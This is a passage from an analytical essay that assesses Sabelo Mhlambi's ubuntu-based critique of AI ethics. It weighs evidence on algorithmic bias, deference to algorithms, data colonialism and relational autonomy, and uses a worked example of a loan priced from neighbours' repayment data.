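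Mhlambi told Stanford HAI that having more data "doesn't solve anything". For COMPAS, that is right about more arrest records, since even a million would reproduce the same gap. But it is too strong as a general rule, because a measure of offending that depended less on where police patrol would help.

Evidence from language models is more mixed. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), Jiafu An and colleagues tested several models on about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned qualifications and names. The models scored women higher than similar men, and black men lower than similar white men, with differences of roughly one to three percentage points in the probability of being hired. Mhlambi had told BU Today that résumé systems mark down both women and black people, so the study supports his example on race but not on gender. The racial gap is about as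 large as the one Patrick Kline and colleagues found among human recruiters in 2022, when distinctively black names reduced the chance of a reply from large American employers by 2.1 percentage points.

Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found the opposite racial pattern in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). When they added realistic details to hiring prompts, such as company descriptions and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the models favoured black over white candidates and women over men, with interview rates differing by up to 12%. Past discrimination in the training text cannot easily explain this by itself. A likely cause is that developers train their models to avoid discrimination and sometimes overcorrect. Decisions made after the data collection can evidently replace an inherited bias with the opposite one.

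*Insidious by Design* (2026), a study by two South African academics who cite the 2020 paper, is closer to Mhlambi's concerns. They gave ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot two story openings for each of 12 names that suggested different racial and gender groups. Another 16 prompts asked about development, for a total of 112. Characters with black African names tended to live in townships, face hardship and depend on their families' sacrifices. Men with Afrikaans names had plans, bursaries and places on engineering courses. None of the answers about development mentioned the theory that colonial extraction produced underdevelopment.

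The study reports no counts or effect sizes and calls its findings suggestive. Its most striking contrasts also seem to be between stories with different openings. The black characters are getting out of bed, while Schalk, the Afrikaner, plans to thank his teachers, which fits the opening where he collects his school certificate. A story about exam success would contain more plans regardless of the character's race.

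The authors interpret the stories of family sacrifice as a Western individualist view of African life, which they connect to Mhlambi's account of personhood. But a story about a black engineer with private ambitions could also count as individualist. Unless the authors say what a story without this bias would look like, the stories can't be used to test the claim about personhood, though a larger study could test the claim about stereotypes.

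### Fingerprinting in Bengal and South Africa

In the Stanford HAI interview, Mhlambi also describes colonial methods of control that later spread to everyone. Mhlambi says that fingerprinting, for example, "originated in South Africa" for monitoring the black population and eventually led to eugenics and Nazi Germany.

In 1858 William Herschel, a British administrator in Bengal, had a contractor named Rajyadhar Konai put a handprint on an agreement. By 1877 Herschel was using fingerprints to identify pensioners, prisoners and people registering deeds. In the 1890s the Bengal police chief Edward Henry and his Indian assistants Azizul Haque and Hem Chandra Bose developed a practical system for classifying prints. Henry took his expertise to South Africa in 1900. The Transvaal later demanded fingerprints from its Indian residents, and Mohandas Gandhi organised resistance to the registration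 law.

The link to eugenics is also doubtful, because Francis Galton coined the term in 1883, nine years before he published his book on fingerprints. Mhlambi's broader point still holds, since Bengal was a colony too and officials there did develop the method on colonial subjects. But fingerprinting is poor evidence for the critique of rationality, because identifying a person by their fingerprints requires no assumption about whether they can reason.

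### Deference to machines

Mhlambi told Stanford HAI that AI's power comes from its scale, its automation and the belief that it will give the rational and correct result. He argues that every epoch has a respected source of truth. The Greeks consulted oracles about whether to go to war, and Europeans later appealed to God's will and then to rationality. Employers and lenders now use AI similarly when they point to its output to justify a decision, and Mhlambi says this "almost frees us from responsibility".

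This sequence oversimplifies the history. *Insidious by Design* cites the historian Rodrigo Ochigame for the view that in the seventeenth century people began treating mathematical algorithms as neutral ways to settle moral and political disputes. By the late nineteenth century, insurers were using statistical averages to justify discriminatory prices. AI is therefore a late example of the authority of calculation, not a successor to it. Earlier authorities also didn't always settle arguments. When the oracle at Delphi told the Athenians in 480 BC to trust in a wooden wall, they debated what it meant, and Themistocles persuaded them that it meant their ships.

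Bender quotes a more specific explanation from the researchers Alexis Baria and Keith Cross. They argue that when a culture ranks reason above emotion, and uses that ranking to put men above women and one race above another, it will trust AI as "the epitome of rational thought". Their explanation is very close to Mhlambi's view, and experiments can test part of it.

People's trust in algorithms varies with the task. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes often chose a human forecaster instead, even when the algorithm was more accurate. Jennifer Logg and colleagues reported the reverse in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). People gave more weight to the same advice if they thought it came from an algorithm, although experienced forecasters did not. Noah Castelo and colleagues offered a partial explanation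 in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2019). People trusted algorithms less for tasks that seemed subjective, and trusted them more when the researchers described the same task as objective. This supports Mhlambi by suggesting that people trust algorithms partly because they appear objective.

More recent experiments have found over-trust more often. Artur Klingbeil and colleagues reported in *Trust and Reliance on AI* (2024) that people followed advice labelled as coming from AI even when it contradicted the available information and their own assessment. Mark Steyvers and colleagues found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025) that users overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers, and that longer explanations made users more confident even though the answers were no better.

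Judges defer less than these participants did. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges in Virginia often departed from the risk tool's recommendations, especially to be lenient with young defendants, whom the tool rates as risky because of their age. In Kentucky, Alex Albright found that judges discriminated when they departed from the score, overriding recommendations of release without money bail more often when a moderate-risk defendant was black.

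The best evidence for Mhlambi's claim about concealment comes from research on blame. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (2022), Yochanan Bigman and colleagues ran eight studies about sexism in hiring. Participants were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, and less inclined to hold the company responsible. This is the escape from responsibility that Mhlambi describes, but it had a different cause. Participants excused the algorithm because they thought it had no prejudiced motive, and they could think that without believing it was rational.

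## Harm to individuals and harm to relationships

Mhlambi argues that the usual account of harm in AI ethics leaves out damage to the relationships through which people become persons. In that account, harm happens to one person at a time, as when a defendant gets the wrong risk score or an employer's software rejects a good candidate.

A system can harm someone through their relationships, for example by refusing a man a loan because of his brother's debts. It can also harm the relationship itself, if the man stops speaking to his brother to protect his credit score. An individualist can easily describe the lost loan, and can describe the estrangement as the loss of something each brother valued. But hardly any audit would record the estrangement, and a relational theory can contribute most by accounting for this kind of harm.

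### Surveillance capitalism and data colonialism

Surveillance capitalism, a term popularised by Shoshana Zuboff, means profiting from predicting and steering people's behaviour. According to Wright, Mhlambi's 2020 paper uses the example of predictive policing, in which the police reduce people to data points and treat them as separate from their community. Mhlambi thinks this weakens both the individual and the community, because it separates a whole from one of its parts.

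Predictive policing is a poor example. Police forces do not forecast crime for profit, although the companies that sell them software do. These systems also don't always treat people as separate. Some forecast crime by place, which puts a whole neighbourhood under suspicion. In 2013, the Chicago police began listing people at high risk of involvement in shootings, using records of who had been arrested with whom. Social media companies also make money from knowing who someone's friends are. Since the industry does not overlook relationships, a better version of Mhlambi's complaint is that companies and police exploit them as information, while the rules that protect people deal with each person separately.

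Mhlambi's second target is data colonialism. In Wright's summary, Mhlambi compares today's search for data with Britain's search for new markets during the industrial revolution. Colonisers created a demand for technology in southern Africa and justified it as progress, and companies now justify collecting data in the name of computing. Following Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, Mollema's *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure* (2024) lists four parts of historical colonialism: taking resources, unequal relations that make the taking easier, unequal shares of the benefits, and ideologies that justify it all.

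The comparison between data collection and colonialism works best for the unequal benefits. Mhlambi told Stanford HAI in 2022 that AI takes data from marginalised communities and delivers the profits to people who are already wealthy. The comparison works less well for the taking itself, because a settler who seizes a farm leaves the family without it, but a company that copies the family's messages does not delete them. The family loses control over the copy and any share of the profits. Critics also object that colonial conquest was violent and data collection isn't. Mollema replies that governments use AI to locate, classify and imprison people. That is true of some systems, but it doesn't make the data collected through a supermarket loyalty card colonial.

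### Mhlambi and Tiribelli on autonomy

In 2023 Mhlambi and the philosopher Simona Tiribelli published *Decolonizing AI Ethics* in the journal *Topoi*. Its critique is narrower than the 2020 paper's and focuses on the principle of autonomy, which in many AI ethics frameworks requires systems to respect people's ability to decide for themselves.

Ethicists borrowed the principle of autonomy from bioethics, where it gives patients the right to decide about their own treatment. *AI4People* (2018), a framework by Luciano Floridi and colleagues, adapts it to AI by calling for a balance between the decisions people keep and those they willingly delegate to machines. Anna Jobin and colleagues reviewed more than 80 frameworks in 2019 and found that autonomy mostly meant control over one's information, freedom to withdraw consent, and freedom from manipulation and surveillance. According to *Rethinking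 Health Recommender Systems for Active Aging*, developers most often apply the principle by giving people notice and asking for their consent.

Mhlambi and Tiribelli argue that the principle reflects a mainly liberal notion of autonomy as rational self-determination. On this view, autonomous people weigh their options and choose for reasons they endorse on reflection. The article thus extends the 2020 paper's critique of rationality as the basis of personhood to the question of who counts as able to decide.

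The article then argues that the principle misses many ways of violating people's autonomy, along with a wider range of harms rooted in colonisation. Tiribelli, in *Inequalities and artificial intelligence* (2023), explains that oppression can limit people's options and also shape the judgments they use to choose among them. A woman who has always heard that engineering is for men may think carefully and then turn down a course that an app recommends. The app lets her decline, so someone checking for consent would find nothing wrong. Tiribelli adds that distributing opportunities fairly is not enough if some people lack the power to use them.

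Mhlambi and Tiribelli propose relational autonomy as a remedy. This is the view that social relations and conditions partly make up, or make possible, a person's ability to decide. They draw on moral philosophy and ubuntu. In a passage that Mollema quotes, they say relational AI would give "individual users and the community" more say over their online experiences.

The definition holds that relationships make autonomy possible and also partly make it up, and how radical the critique is depends on which claim it relies on. Most liberals already accept the first, since nobody learns to deliberate alone. They could keep the principle of autonomy and conclude that it requires better schools, more honest advice and real alternatives. The second claim is stronger. It implies that a wife whose husband controls her life is not autonomous, however well she reasons and even if she approves of the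 arrangement. This recognizes a problem that asking for her consent would not reveal, but it also lets outsiders dismiss her choices as not really her own. Decolonial theorists have particular reason to be careful about this, because colonial officials often claimed to be rescuing women from local customs.

The charge that AI ethics recognises only individuals is also too broad. *Beyond the Algorithm*, a paper on clinical AI in Africa, notes that widely used frameworks already mention solidarity, participation and collective well-being. It objects that these remain high-level principles and that evaluators pay less attention to them. That seems right, because a developer can easily show that users ticked a consent box but has no comparable test for solidarity.

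*Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) supports a different replacement for autonomy, the bioethicist Kevin Behrens's principle of "respect for persons". The principle covers both communal relations and individual choices, and it also applies to people with a reduced capacity to reason. It protects people with severe cognitive disabilities better than any principle of autonomy, including a relational one, because some of them cannot make the relevant decisions even with support.

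### A loan decided by other people's data

Suppose Naledi asks for a loan. For every 100 rand it lends, the lender earns 10 if the borrower repays and loses 90 if the borrower defaults, so it breaks even when the chance of default is 10%. Naledi's own record suggests a chance of 8%:

expected profit = 0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 90 = 2

The lender should approve the loan. But Naledi's relatives and neighbours have agreed to share their repayment records in return for cheaper credit. Many of them missed payments after a local factory closed, and the lender's model has learned that people with such connections default more often. It raises her estimated risk to 12%:

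expected profit = 0.88 × 10 − 0.12 × 90 = −2

The lender now turns her down, although nothing in her own record has changed.

Individual consent addresses part of this problem. The neighbours knew what they were sharing and could have refused, and Naledi agreed to a credit check. But the neighbours' consent was enough to release their records, so nobody had to ask Naledi, even though she was the one harmed and they received the discount. If 200 people have shared their data, one person's withdrawal won't noticeably change her score. She can't protect herself by withholding her own record either, because the lender can estimate her risk from theirs.

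Economists can explain Naledi's loss without a theory of personhood. They would call it an externality, a cost that a transaction imposes on someone outside it. The relational harm comes later, when people learn how the scores work and so have a reason to avoid relatives who are short of money, perhaps just when those relatives most need help. This would leave the community worse off even if everyone had consented to sharing their data.

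Anti-discrimination law fills part of the gap. If most of the neighbours belong to one ethnic group, Naledi might have a claim in some countries even if she does not. In 2015 the European Union's Court of Justice considered the case of a Bulgarian electricity company that had put its meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mainly Roma district. The complainant ran a shop there and was not Roma, but the court held that the law on ethnic discrimination could protect her too, because she suffered the same treatment as her neighbours.

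But such laws cover only certain characteristics, and living near people who lost their factory jobs is not usually one of them. Lenders can also often defend using a measure that predicts default accurately. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* describes a bank whose algorithm grants fewer loans to an ethnic minority. The gap disappears after controlling for income, assets, education and credit history, but the minority does worse on those measures because of injustice elsewhere. People can agree on these facts and still disagree about whether the algorithm is biased.

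Data protection law helps in a different way. In the European Union, Naledi's score is her personal data even if the lender worked it out from other people's records. The Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that producing a credit score can count as an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily, which strengthens an applicant's right to challenge a refusal. But these rights belong to individual applicants and don't let the neighbourhood decide whether a lender may pool its residents' records.

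Group privacy, the idea that groups as well as individuals have a claim to privacy, best addresses this gap. It remains mostly a proposal, and it is hard to apply to groups that exist only in a company's software. The people whose records affected Naledi's score do not meet and have no spokesperson. Even if they voted, those with good records might outvote the rest to keep their discount.

Naledi's most natural complaint is individualist: the lender should judge her by her own record. A rule requiring this would get her the loan without any appeal to ubuntu. But it would also forbid arrangements that people value. Members of a stokvel, a South African savings club, may lend to one another partly because of what they know about each other's families and circumstances. They choose their fellow members, agree on the rules and share the returns, whereas Naledi and her lender do not. Unlike a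 simple ban on using other people's data, Mhlambi's approach can explain why using personal connections is acceptable in the stokvel but objectionable in the lender's model.

### Birhane and her critics

In *Algorithmic injustice*, Birhane (2021) also proposes a shift "from rational to relational" and cites Mhlambi's 2020 paper. Her argument is more about knowledge than personhood. She says data scientists have inherited the ideal of a detached observer from Descartes and Newton, and remove context from data in pursuit of that ideal. Following the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins, she gives priority to what people learn from living through injustice. In Naledi's case, that might mean asking residents why they missed payments, and they would mention the factory. Ubuntu is only one of her sources, alongside Black feminism, complexity science, cognitive science and the work of the Russian thinker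 Mikhail Bakhtin.

In *Against Relationality*, a reply to Birhane, Mimi St. Johns accepts that Western rationality has long been involved in colonialism, but points out that Western thinkers such as Hannah Arendt and Theodor Adorno made that case themselves. She traces "lived experience" to the German philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey and notes that the writer Ernst Jünger, an opponent of liberal democracy, used the idea to describe the First World War. Appeals to experience can therefore serve reactionary politics as easily as progressive politics. She also argues that health researchers need statistics to show that Black women have more pregnancy complications. Finally, she argues that Birhane idealises the Global South by overlooking patriarchy and hierarchy in traditional communities.

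Kwak and Stefflbauer, in *Analytic Relationality and the Relational Ethics of the Global South*, defend Birhane. They acknowledge that analytic philosophers also have relational theories, but say these focus on individual actors and responsibility within Western companies and institutions. This is a good answer to the charge that Birhane overlooks Western thought, because a theory can cover relationships and still leave out the people a company harms abroad. They also object, less convincingly, that the analytic theories presume everyone has equal moral status, when Western technology harms the Global South disproportionately. But unequal treatment doesn't show that people have unequal status, and it is wrong partly because their status is equal.

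Both papers are about Birhane, and neither assesses Mhlambi's argument. St. Johns's points about lived experience hardly affect his argument, since he relies mainly on a history of the idea of the person. Her point about Western relational thought applies to the sharp contrast in his 2020 paper, but it has little force against the 2023 article, which draws on Western moral philosophy as well as ubuntu. Tiribelli credits feminist ethics and communitarianism. She also wants to use AI to find patterns of injustice in large datasets, which St. Johns would presumably welcome.

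The charge of idealisation affects Mhlambi most. He criticises the Western tradition for excluding women from full personhood, so he needs to explain how communities with their own patriarchal traditions would avoid doing the same. He could say that such communities fail to live up to ubuntu. But Maris defends liberalism in the same way when he separates Locke's principles from Locke's conduct, and Mhlambi would have to accept this defence for both traditions or for neither.

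### Whether the critique gives usable guidance

Birhane says that she does not offer a list of "implementable solutions". Mhlambi and Tiribelli, in a passage Mollema quotes, say that a single framework for the effects of colonisation would be infeasible because people experienced colonisation in such different ways. Mollema replies that local efforts have enough in common to support a general approach. But Kinfe Yilma doubts that ubuntu's norms are clear enough for the purpose, and concluded in 2025 that African AI policies do not offer a clear ethical framework either.

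The Ethics Lab at the University of Cape Town made a related complaint in *Beyond a buzzword* (2025), finding that writers on AI often invoke ubuntu without letting it change their analysis. A reader can check for this by deleting the word "ubuntu" and seeing whether any recommendation changes. A call for transparent and inclusive AI, for example, would read the same without it.

The lab thinks ubuntu is useful for thinking about consent, autonomy and privacy. The usual liberal model treats privacy as a personal right to control one's data, and consent as a separate transaction that makes collecting that data legitimate. A relational view challenges this because one person's data affects others, as Naledi's neighbours' data affected her. But the lab attributes this challenge to relational frameworks "like but not limited to Ubuntu". The useful idea is that data is relational, which people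 can accept without adopting ubuntu's account of the person.

*Decoloniality impact assessment for AI* turns the critique into a questionnaire. Developers first ask whether a system will affect communities in the Global South, whether it involves cross-border data transfers or mineral resources, and whether it risks privileging Western knowledge. If any answer is yes, they carry out a full assessment and revisit it as the system changes. The questionnaire is specific enough to use, but its first step excludes very few systems because all computer hardware depends on minerals. Naledi's lender also couldn't tell from those opening questions whether to use her neighbours' records.

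To protect individual applicants, a regulator could set a more precise test, requiring lenders to calculate each score with and without other people's data and to justify any refusal that depends on the difference. Naledi's score would be 12% with that data and 8% without it. The lender would also have to consult residents before pooling their records, which would give the community a say in how the pooling affects its relationships.

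Tiribelli (2026), in *Decolonizing AI Ethics and Governance*, looks beyond ubuntu to the ethics of the Mapuche of Chile and Argentina and the Māori of New Zealand. She argues that mainstream AI ethics largely lacks the relational values these traditions share, and proposes combining Indigenous and Western approaches through "Two-Eyed Seeing". The Mi'kmaw elders Albert and Murdena Marshall developed this idea in Canada. It means seeing with the strengths of Indigenous knowledge through one eye and those of Western knowledge through the other. This avoids forcing a choice between individual consent and community authority, but it does not settle what to do when they conflict, for example if a village council agreed to share everyone's medical records with researchers but one resident refused.

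### Protecting individuals from their communities

In *Relational Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Virginia Dignum, a computer scientist who supports a relational approach, quotes a proposal from clinical ethics that would allow a breach of an ethical principle if it is "more likely to enhance communal relationships". She suggests extending such rules to AI, but this one could go against the resident. It might also let a clinic's software tell a family that their daughter is taking contraceptives, on the grounds that secrets divide families, and the family might well become more harmonious if she then gave in.

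People sometimes need to keep secrets from relatives. In an experiment in rural Kenya, Pamela Jakiela and Owen Ozier (2016) gave villagers money to invest and varied whether others could see the returns. Women gave up some expected income to hide how much they had received, especially when relatives were present. They may still have wanted to help their families, but on their own terms, and a lender that collected data from whole families could take that choice away.

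Mhlambi's account offers individuals some protection. Wright reports that Mhlambi's version of ubuntu recognises people's liberty to make choices and treats the loss of privacy as an injury to human dignity. But ubuntu also values social harmony, and if harmony can outweigh dignity, the daughter in the clinic has little protection. If dignity must always come first, the clinic must keep her secret even if telling the family would bring them closer.

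The second reading suggests requiring both kinds of consent. Researchers would need the council's approval to use the village's records, and each resident could still refuse to take part. The council could then stop a study that harmed the village as a whole, but could not enroll anyone against their will. A resident who refused would keep her own record out of the study, though the researchers might still learn a good deal about her from her relatives' records.
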